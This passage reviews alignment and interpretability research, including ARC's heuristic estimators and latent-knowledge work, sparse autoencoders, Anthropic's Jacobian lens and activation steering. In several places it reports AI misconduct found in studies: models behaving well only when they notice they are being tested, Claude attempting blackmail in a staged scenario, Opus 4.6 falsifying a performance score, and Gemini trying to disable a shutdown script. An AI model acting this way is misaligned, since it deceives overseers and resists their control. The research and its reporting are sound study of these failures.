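The authors wanted to turn this kind of reasoning into an algorithm, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns the best current guess of the quantity's value. They listed six conditions it should meet. For example, the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and repeating an argument should not change the estimate. They knew of no estimator that meets all six, and their main open problem was to find a good one. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

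The other use for such estimators, besides anomaly detection, was to estimate the probability of rare outputs. In an example from a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, a model might behave well until it detects that the year is 2032. Random tests would almost never catch this. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of the talk, covers experiments on small language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internals did better than plain random sampling but worse than black-box methods that favour inputs likely to cause the rare output and then correct for the bias. ARC then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights.

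### Trying to beat random sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reorganised its work around a narrower goal, which *Competing with sampling* explains. The obvious way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on N random inputs and take the average. This gives an expected squared error of Var/N, where Var is the variance of the output. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that an algorithm can always do at least as well in about the same time, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. The explanation can be about as long as the network's list of weights, and people need not be able to understand it. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it never relies on untested inputs behaving like tested ones.

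Understanding structure could greatly reduce the sampling needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so estimating it by sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one's probability separately, with about three million runs in total.

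This goal gives the Alignment Research Center (ARC) a simple baseline for measuring progress, which the 2021 game lacked. The goal is not fully precise, though, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and without the mechanistic requirement, sampling would trivially satisfy the principle.

The clearest result so far comes from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied simple networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Their algorithm starts from the known distribution of inputs and calculates how it changes from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network. It does this by tracking averages, how units vary together, and higher-order statistics that measure departures from a bell curve.

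For a network with n units per layer, they prove that reaching a given small error takes less computation than sampling by a factor of n. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and a particular class of activation functions. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, their best algorithms outperformed sampling across a very wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grew as the events they were estimating became rarer.

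But the main results are for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A trained network has structure that an estimator must find and use, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not worked out how to do this. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from 2026, one of its researchers writes that the group does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure here would be "a huge red flag". He lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and says it is mostly set aside for now, because nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture.

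*Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by the group's returning executive director, gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. The plan depends on whether finding an explanation of a network is not much harder than training it, and the post gives this less than even odds. It also gives a significant probability that, if the approach fails, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

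The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also started a new contest with the competition platform AIcrowd, asking entrants to improve on ARC's estimation algorithms for random networks. The organisers can measure an entry's error, whereas in the 2022 contest they had to think of a counterexample.

### Reading knowledge out of real models

Meanwhile, other researchers took up the problem with existing language models. Burns, Ye, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search. For each yes-or-no question they wrote one statement in which the answer is yes (x⁺) and one in which it is no (x⁻), and recorded the model's activations for both. After removing the average difference between the two groups, they trained a linear probe p to minimise

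(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, since exactly one of the statements is true. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to both. Training uses no human labels for which answers are correct, so the probe can't learn mistakes from them. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average 4% more accurate than asking the model directly. It stayed accurate when the researchers prompted models to give wrong answers.

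The weakness is that features other than truth also fit this formula. Farquhar, Varma, Kenton and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that a probe can satisfy it perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. In one experiment, they added a random word to half of a set of film reviews and a different word to the rest, and probes learned to detect the word instead of whether the review was positive. In another, probes picked up the opinion of a character mentioned in the text. This is close to the 2021 problem, because the training cannot separate what the model knows from what somebody in the text believes.

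Labelled examples help elicit latent knowledge in some cases. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes could still recover the correct answers from the models' activations, even on questions harder than the ones the probes were trained on.

More recent experiments train models to keep a secret and then try to elicit it. Cywiński, Ryd, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model, for example, gave answers suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective techniques mostly involved writing the beginning of a reply and letting the model continue it, without using the model's internals.

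In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua, Dumas and colleagues (2025) came closer to ARC's original reporter by training language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The trained models could recover facts that the other model had learned in earlier training, even when those facts did not appear in the text that model was processing.

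In all of this work, the researchers know the right answer, either because the question is easy or because they planted the secret themselves, so they can check whether a method works. They couldn't check it the same way in ARC's worst case, where the model knows things no human does. These results are good evidence that language models hold information they do not report and that people can often extract it, but much weaker evidence that a reporter trained on easy cases would stay honest on hard ones.

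### Abandoned, broken up or transformed

There is a fairly strong case that ARC abandoned ELK, if ELK means the 2021 project of finding a training strategy for an honest reporter. ARC no longer pursues most of the strategies in the report, and its 2026 plan does not depend on a reporter. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), an outside visitor's account, says ARC has since moved on from ELK. The visitor had also found it hard to see what experiments ELK implied for current models, which may help explain why a more concrete goal was attractive. But there is no sign that ARC thinks the problem is impossible or unimportant.

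The case that the agenda was transformed rests on continuity in its people and aims. Paul Christiano, an author of the 2021 report, is a senior author of the 2026 paper on random networks. The Shallow Review's entry *Heuristic explanations* still gives the worst case as the agenda's target and lists ELK as a related topic. But to estimate how often a model causes a catastrophe, researchers need some way to recognise one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed in 2025 to use an automated catastrophe detector, and concedes that a smarter model could fool it. This is the vault problem again, and the proposal leaves it mostly out of scope. The 2026 plan also requires a way to tell an AI that makes the world good from one that makes its user think so. ARC considers choosing what to align a model to, which includes this question, the most neglected part of the agenda.

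"Broken up" therefore describes the record best. ARC kept the worst-case ambition and the search for explanations but set aside the question of honest reporting, which researchers elsewhere kept working on while mostly giving up the worst case. ELK counts as a dropped agenda because ARC, its main group, stopped its original line of work, though no experiment or proof forced it to. If ARC uses its estimators to catch sensor tampering in a trained network, "transformed" will become the better description. If the estimators fail on trained networks and anomaly detection remains a low priority, ARC will have abandoned ELK in substance too.

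## Sparse autoencoders and the retreat from full reverse engineering

A linear probe finds only the properties that a researcher has thought to look for and has labelled examples of. Work on eliciting latent knowledge had much the same limit, because someone always had to choose the question. Sparse autoencoders learn to break a model's activations into parts without questions or labels. In 2023 and 2024, many researchers hoped that these parts would add up to a complete list of the concepts the model uses. Such a list would have been a big step towards full reverse engineering, which means explaining everything a network computes in terms people can follow. This is the most ambitious aim of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that tries to work out the algorithms inside a network.

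### Why single neurons are hard to read

A single neuron in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers can seldom find concepts by checking which texts make each neuron respond.

The standard explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A model has to keep track of many more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, usually spread over many neurons. Because there are more concepts than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so the concepts interfere with one another. This interference does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at a time.

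In a toy model with two neurons and three concepts, legal language might have the direction (1, 0), DNA sequences (0, 1) and French text (−0.6, −0.8). A text that contains only the French concept, at strength 5, produces the activations 5 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (−3, −4). The first neuron goes up with legal language and down with French, so an activation of 0 could mean that the text is neither legal nor French, or that it is a French contract and the two contributions cancel.

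### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network with two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector **x** and computes a longer list of numbers **z**, called latents:

**z** = ReLU(W_enc **x** + **b**_enc)

W_enc is a matrix of weights, **b**_enc is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The latents far outnumber the entries of **x**. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on activation vectors of 2,304 entries.

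The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the latents:

**x̂** = W_dec **z** + **b**_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the latents. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average, over many activation vectors, of

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**z**‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents times a constant λ, and it penalises the SAE for using many latents at once. Together they push the SAE to describe each activation accurately with only a few directions.

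In the toy model, suppose the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns are both the three concept directions, and the constants are zero. For the French text, **x** = (−3, −4). The encoder computes −3 for legal language and −4 for DNA, which ReLU turns into zeros, and (−0.6)(−3) + (−0.8)(−4) = 5 for French. The SAE therefore represents two ambiguous numbers with one active feature, French. The decoder reconstructs **x** exactly, as 5 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (−3, −4). With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

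The same toy model shows how training can go wrong. A text about gene patents might contain legal language at strength 3 and DNA at strength 4, so **x** = (3, 4). The SAE represents both correctly, with a loss of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. If it had learned one direction for gene patents, (0.6, 0.8), a single latent at strength 5 would reconstruct the same vector with a loss of 0.5. The penalty therefore favors merging concepts that often occur together, a problem researchers call composition. In a related problem, absorption, a latent for a general concept fails to activate on some examples because a more specific latent covers them.

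Training produces latents without labels. People work out what each one means by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, or by asking a language model to read those texts and write a description.

### The hope of a complete list

Anthropic researchers published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023, and a separate group reported similar work at about the same time. Both groups applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to small language models, and the early latents included ones for DNA sequences and legal terminology. Many people hoped to list all of a model's concepts, so that an auditor could look for dangerous ones that nobody had thought to test for. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, has called this plan "enumerative safety", and it depends on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of the model's computation.

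Work on SAEs grew quickly. In 2024 researchers trained them on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team listed its two main goals that year as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on SAEs. It also released Gemma Scope, a large public set of SAEs for Google's open Gemma models. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) lists eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, six of them from late April through July 2024.

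Researchers compared most of these designs on one measure, how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations at a given level of sparsity. They could steadily improve the scores, but they didn't know the true list of a model's concepts, so they couldn't check whether a better score meant the SAE had found a better list.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same Google DeepMind team, reported on whether SAEs helped with a task that people outside interpretability would care about. They reasoned that SAEs should already make something new possible if they were going to support ambitious plans later.

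The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including jailbreaks, which are worded to get past a model's refusals. The team expected probes on SAE latents to outperform ordinary linear probes on jailbreaks absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe uses every entry of the activation vector, so it can pick up incidental patterns in the training data. A probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less prone to this.

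The team read activations at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training prompts were harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. The team added four kinds of jailbreak to harmful requests, three of them role-play scripts and one a string of characters found by an automated attack. To keep probes from reacting only to alarming words, they also wrapped some harmful text in harmless instructions, such as a request to count its words.

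The test prompts came from different datasets than the training prompts and included two jailbreaks and two harmless wrappers absent from the training set. There were 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 validation prompts of the same kind and 3,850 test prompts. The team trained on the weaker jailbreaks where strength varied, to make the test harder.

The score was the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

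| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE latent | Much worse, and could not fit the training set | Below the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE latents | Near perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

The SAE probes therefore did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected them to do best. The team suspected that its original SAEs had seen too little real conversation, so it trained new ones on chat data and fine-tuned the old ones. Both changes helped, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Several variations on the fine-tuning made no clear difference, perhaps because the setup was too noisy to detect one.

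To test whether the SAEs were losing relevant information, the team also trained ordinary linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of on the original activations. With the original Gemma Scope SAEs, the score dropped by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on the new ones, so the reconstructions were missing some of the information the linear probes needed.

The one positive result came from preparing the data. One of the best latents for telling the two training sets apart seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless set contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. The researchers removed this and several other formatting differences, and doubted that they would have noticed the question marks using only linear probes, without reading the data by hand. The clean-up also helped the linear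 probes, so the comparison somewhat understates what the SAEs contributed.

Smith and colleagues could not say why the SAE probes performed worse. The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts. If it does, the SAEs may have learned those concepts badly or missed some of them. The SAEs may also represent incidental patterns just as accurately as the relevant ones, in which case a sparse probe would not favor the right latents.

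The team also based its decision on other groups' disappointing results with SAEs for probing, for removing dangerous knowledge from models and, in AxBench, for steering. The few clear successes were mostly on narrow or contrived tasks. SAEs also had known defects, such as absorption and weak activations that people could not interpret. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find cases where they beat simpler methods. It announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment" and guessed that the field had invested too much in them. It also said that SAEs were not useless and that others should continue to work on their basic flaws.

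### The same question on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues asked a broader version of the question. Their paper is often cited as independent support for Google DeepMind's result, but its senior author, Neel Nanda, leads the DeepMind team, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both projects. The evidence and most of the work are still separate.

The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to checking grammar. For each task, they tested whether adding SAE probes would help a practitioner who already had five standard methods. The practitioner would pick whichever method did best on validation data, and the researchers then measured how that method did on fresh test data. This prevents the common mistake of choosing a method by its test scores. With enough SAE probes, one of them will beat the standard methods on the test data by luck.

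With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, making one class rare, flipping up to half the labels, or changing the style or language of the test prompts. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions.

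One latent in the language tests was labeled "mentions of living rooms", but it tracked an English expression rather than the idea of a living room. It found the phrase "living room" in English sentences with a score of 0.99. On the same sentences in French, the score fell to 0.64 because the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Many early results favoured SAEs, but their advantage shrank or disappeared after fairer comparisons with ordinary probes. When SAE probes could use a whole text instead of only its last word, the share of tasks they won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% once the researchers gave the standard probes a good way to use the whole text too. SAEs had also seemed unusually good at finding faults in datasets, such as the many mislabelled sentences in a widely used grammar test, but ordinary probes could find the same faults. In *Takeaways From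 Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two lead researchers describe this as a repeated pattern and admit that they had wanted SAEs to win. They still thought SAEs made such faults much easier to find in practice, because public tools already displayed the latents with descriptions.

They also tested eight SAE designs to see whether newer ones made better probes. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Better reconstruction scores had therefore led to little or no improvement on this task.

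### Known features and random directions

Because the true features of real activations are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues, who had no link to the Google DeepMind team, tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. Each activation had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. In the more realistic version of the data, some directions appeared far more often than others. The researchers trained four kinds of SAE on these activations and gave each one the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

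All four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, which researchers would normally consider decent. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them the most frequent ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents and sets the rest to zero, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another design, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200. An SAE can therefore find nearly all the true directions under favourable conditions. But it can also reconstruct activations well without finding them, and most of the field was working to improve reconstruction scores in 2024.

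The researchers also trained SAEs on real language models while keeping part of each SAE fixed at random values. If the usual tests measure how well an SAE has learned a model's concepts, these SAEs should do much worse than fully trained ones. The table gives reconstruction scores for one SAE design and scores on the other two tests for another.

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Random decoder directions | Random encoder weights |
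|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of a probe on one latent (guessing gives 0.50) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Changing one fact about a topic without disturbing others | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The probing result is the most damaging. An SAE with tens of thousands of latents will have some that match almost any concept by chance, so finding a match is weak evidence that the SAE learned the concept.

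The study's headline comparison understates the gaps on reconstruction and fact editing because it relies on a looser baseline, whose decoder directions started at random but could move up to about 37 degrees during training. This baseline scored 0.79 on reconstruction and matched a trained SAE on fact editing. In a third test, one language model described each latent and a second used the description to predict which texts would activate it. The looser baseline scored 0.88 on this test, against 0.90 for a trained SAE. The baseline had a good deal of room to learn. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given concept, and turning it 37 degrees towards the concept gives a cosine similarity of about 0.6, where 1 means the same direction. The researchers present their findings as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not as a verdict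 on SAEs in general.

### Did the probing test measure the right thing?

Marks objected that the probing experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which was not the hypothesis people drew conclusions about. Even if an SAE broke a model's activations perfectly into concepts people understand, he would not expect a probe on a few of its latents to work much better on new data than an ordinary probe. He thought the case for the idea had been weak from the start, and that people could learn little about SAEs in particular from its failure.

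A commenter on *Takeaways* made a similar point. The probing study read every task at the same layer, but a model may represent some concepts only at other layers. It may also have no single direction for a complicated property, such as whether one sentence follows from another. In such cases an ordinary probe can add up hundreds of weak clues, which a probe on a few latents can't do even if those latents are perfect. One reply agreed that the results mattered little to people who only want SAEs to discover features, but counted them against the hope that SAEs would be more widely useful. A later reply conceded that the choice of layer somewhat favoured ordinary probes but doubted that it mattered much.

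Nanda replied to Marks that several failures together had changed his view. SAEs had lost on a number of practical tasks, their internal problems kept surfacing, and their successes were few and mostly niche. He admitted that the probing result had more emotional weight than the others, and said his own team disagreed about how much it mattered. But he argued that if people justified SAEs on practical grounds, SAEs should work on tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted a score slightly worse than the linear probe's, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

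Marks's objection is persuasive against the probes built from a few latents, and Google DeepMind's researchers also became less sure that even an ideal SAE should do better in that comparison. The objection doesn't apply to two of the other results. The probes on reconstructed activations could use every entry and still lost accuracy on new prompts, so the reconstructions were missing information. The living-room latent failed a test of whether latents correspond to concepts. Both results count against the claim that existing SAEs give a complete and clean list of concepts.

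Commenters still disagreed about how far the conclusion should reach. Marks accepted that anyone who had been counting on enumerative safety should update a lot. But he argued that when an ordinary probe wins and nobody uses its direction to understand the model, the win belongs to plain machine learning and is evidence that interpretability as a whole is less useful than people thought. He still saw a role for interpretability where no data can separate a good mechanism from a bad one, as with the honest reporter and the human simulator in the work on eliciting latent knowledge. Another commenter doubted that such cases would be common if people put enough effort into collecting better data.

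### From reverse engineering to "pragmatic" work

Nanda's aims changed during 2025. In a July interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models fully, but that catching 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would still help if people combined it with other safeguards.

At the end of November, his team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to "pragmatic" interpretability. Researchers choose a concrete goal that matters for advanced AI and find a task on today's models that stands in for it. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes or reading a model's written reasoning, and develop a complicated new method only if those fail.

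The team was unusually critical of its own SAE work, which had taken up much of 2024, and thought it had made significant tactical errors. In the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team learned little about whether SAEs could do what it hoped, because it measured progress by reconstruction and sparsity. Nobody could say what better but still imperfect reconstruction meant for any practical purpose. The team learned much more from working on concrete tasks.

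Its main example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model was behaving well because it had become better at noticing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. Nanda used the same case in a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), to argue that interpretability researchers should show that their work is useful on concrete tasks.

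A second case did not require access to activations. Some models tried to disable a script that was about to shut them down. The DeepMind team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and concluded that the model was confused because its instructions to finish a set of maths problems conflicted with the shutdown. When the prompt included an instruction that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

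Google DeepMind's team therefore stopped prioritising research on better SAEs in early 2025, and by the end of the year it had also given up complete reverse engineering as its main aim. It kept SAEs for exploratory work, where they had helped researchers find hidden goals in models and internal signals for whether a model knows facts about a person or place, and it said it could not rule out success for more ambitious work. The evidence behind the first decision was much stronger than any that ended the original ELK programme, because the team had made a prediction, tested it and seen it fail. The second decision was more a judgement about where an additional researcher would be most useful.

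Arb Research's 2025 review gave pragmatic interpretability its own heading and defined it partly by contrast with complete reverse engineering. Sparse coding was still the review's largest interpretability heading, so dropping it was one team's decision, not the field's.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the Sonnet 4.5 work, does not fully share DeepMind's approach. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey finds concrete tasks useful for confirming a result at the end but is wary of letting them guide the research. The Sonnet experiment started from curiosity about what would happen if the model thought it was in real use.

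### Anthropic's continued work on internals

Anthropic kept using sparse decompositions, and while researchers were arguing about DeepMind's results, it published work on cross-layer transcoders. Like SAEs, transcoders use sparse latents, but they learn to reproduce the computation between layers and not just the activations at one layer. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph, which shows which latents influenced which others as the model went from a particular prompt to its answer.

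This is still a kind of reverse engineering, but of one answer at a time. In the exchange that Marks copied to the Alignment Forum, one participant liked the attribution-graph papers partly because they allowed for the possibility that people might have to adjust the decomposition by hand, which meant giving up the idea that the method uncovers a model's true set of concepts. Google DeepMind also recommended attribution graphs as a standard tool for anyone who can generate them easily.

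In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Lindsey is among its authors, and so is Subhash Kantamneni, whose own probing study had found so little benefit in SAEs. The method, called the Jacobian lens, looks for the directions in a model's activations that make it more likely to say a particular word, now or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

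J_ℓ = E[∂**h**_final,t′ / ∂**h**_ℓ,t]

Here **h**_ℓ,t is the activation vector at layer ℓ and text position t, and **h**_final,t′ is the vector at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in **h**_ℓ,t would change **h**_final,t′. E averages over positions and a thousand prompts, which removes effects specific to one text. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the model's final step for turning activations into words gives a ranked list of words.

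An SAE learns its directions, and researchers then have to work out what each one means. The Jacobian lens has one direction for each entry in the model's vocabulary, so every direction is already labeled. Gurnee and colleagues still assume that each activation is a sum of a few directions. They use the name J-space for the part of a model's activity that sums of a few lens directions can describe.

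The results are good evidence that J-space affects what a model does, which an accurate probe alone would not show. In one experiment in Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the lens partway through, though neither the question nor the answer contained it. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. When they removed J-space entirely, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning almost disappeared.

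Anthropic also used the lens to check for bad behaviour. In a staged scenario where an AI email assistant could blackmail an executive, the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.5's J-space before it had written anything. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in the ordinary version of this test, but it sometimes did when the researchers turned off the directions associated with being tested. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the word "manipulation" appeared while the model was falsifying a performance score.

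Some of these readings need more interpretation than others. While Opus 4.6 was deciding to edit the score, the lens showed "realistic". Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the model wanted its fake data to look plausible. That's a reasonable guess, but a single word is weak evidence of an intention. Unlike the spider example, the audit example also isn't supported by an intervention.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. It mostly captures only concepts that match a single vocabulary entry, and its readings in roughly the first third of the model's layers are noisy and hard to interpret. J-space holds only a few dozen concepts at once and accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. The rest covers things like grammar and recalling simple facts, which a complete list of the model's concepts would also have needed to include.

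## Activation steering, its early promise and later comparisons with prompting

Activation steering changes a model's activations as it runs, whereas probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) read them. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit, for example, researchers subtracted one direction from the model's activations and misaligned behaviour reappeared. In 2023 several groups hoped steering would become a general way to control language models, and much of the later research tested whether it does this better than prompting.

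### How to make a steering vector

The most widely tested recipe is Contrastive Activation Addition, from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. The researchers start with multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the behaviour in question and the other shows its opposite. The behaviour might be sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. They run each question through the model twice, once with the letter of each answer added at the end, and record the activations at one layer, at the position of that letter. The steering vector is the average difference:

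**v** = (1/N) Σ [**a**(qᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − **a**(qᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Here N is the number of questions, qᵢ is a question, yᵢ⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour and yᵢ⁻ is the other answer. This is the same as averaging the activations for all the yᵢ⁺ answers and subtracting the average for all the yᵢ⁻ answers. At run time, the researchers change the activations **h** at the same layer, at every position after the user's prompt, to

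**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

The multiplier α sets the strength. A positive α should produce more of the behaviour and a negative one less.

Suppose a layer has only two activations. A question about politics gives (5, 1) with the sycophantic answer and (1, 0) with the other, a difference of (4, 1). A question about poetry gives (2, 6) and (0, 7), a difference of (2, −1). The average difference is **v** = (3, 0). The two topics produce different activations, but the topic mostly cancels out because both answers in a pair are to the same question.

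In a new conversation the activations might be (1, 4). Steering with α = 1 changes them to (4, 4), and α = −1 changes them to (−2, 4). The remaining layers use the new numbers, and the model's weights stay the same. With α = 10 the result would be (31, 4), far from anything the model computes without steering. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers made the text worse, so they used a limited range.

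### What the 2023 papers claimed

*Inference-Time Intervention* (June 2023) used labelled questions and answers to find a direction associated with true statements, then shifted the activations of open models in that direction while they answered. Two months later, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) used only a single pair of prompts. It subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result to the activations of GPT-2-XL, a small language model from OpenAI. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered one with a declaration of love. With a similar vector for weddings, added at the best layer, the model brought up weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without steering.

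A later version of their paper also reported that steering led to less toxic text than prompting did. On OPT, an open model from Meta, the average toxicity score was 0.134 without any intervention, 0.112 with steering and 0.200 with prompting. But the researchers took the prompting score from an earlier paper, and OPT had not been trained to follow instructions, so prompting had little chance of doing well.

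*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) made the broadest claims. It used directions in a model's activations both to read and to control properties such as honesty and power-seeking. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, it improved accuracy by 18.1 percentage points over asking the model directly.

Panickssery and colleagues made the most careful comparison with prompting that year. They tested seven behaviours on the chat versions of Llama 2, with and without a system prompt (instructions a developer puts before the conversation). The table shows the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter model gave to the answer showing the behaviour, over 50 new questions.

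| Behaviour | Neither | Steering only | System prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Accepting correction | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
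| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

In multiple-choice tests, steering alone beat the prompt on four behaviours, and adding steering to the prompt improved results on five. Steering did not help with sycophancy. The steering vectors also changed the model's free-form answers.

Steering appealed to safety researchers partly because it took little compute. Panickssery and colleagues could make a steering vector in under five minutes on one graphics processor, with no training. Turner and colleagues also thought steering might bring out abilities that no prompt could. For example, a model that has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians might be able to write eloquent mathematics but assign such text so low a probability that no prompt would produce it. Steering could perhaps activate both abilities at once.

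The other attraction was that steering might work on an uncooperative model. A deceptive model could ignore an instruction to be honest, but changing its activations does not require it to follow instructions.

Sceptics asked whether steering added anything to fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights through further training. One commenter on the forum post *Steering Llama 2 with Contrastive Activation Additions* argued that fine-tuning had nearly eliminated sycophancy and that steering achieved nothing further. The reply was that both methods had brought sycophancy close to zero, so the test could not show an extra benefit.

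### Steering individual inputs the wrong way

The early papers mostly reported averages. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) examined the effects on individual inputs. It applied the Llama 2 recipe to two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, on 40 datasets, most of them about a model's personality or attitudes.

For each question, the researchers took the logit of the answer showing the behaviour and subtracted the logit of the other answer. A logit is the raw score a model gives an answer before converting scores to probabilities. They repeated the subtraction for seven values of α between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the differences. If the difference rises from −1 to 2 over that range, the slope is 1. A negative slope means the vector does the opposite of what the researchers intended.

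For every behaviour, the slope varied widely from one question to the next, and in several datasets it was negative for almost half of the questions. Some of the variation came from features unrelated to the behaviour. For example, a vector might work better when the desired answer was "B" rather than "A", or "Yes" rather than "No". Tan and colleagues had already balanced these letters and words in their training examples, so balancing doesn't fix the problem.

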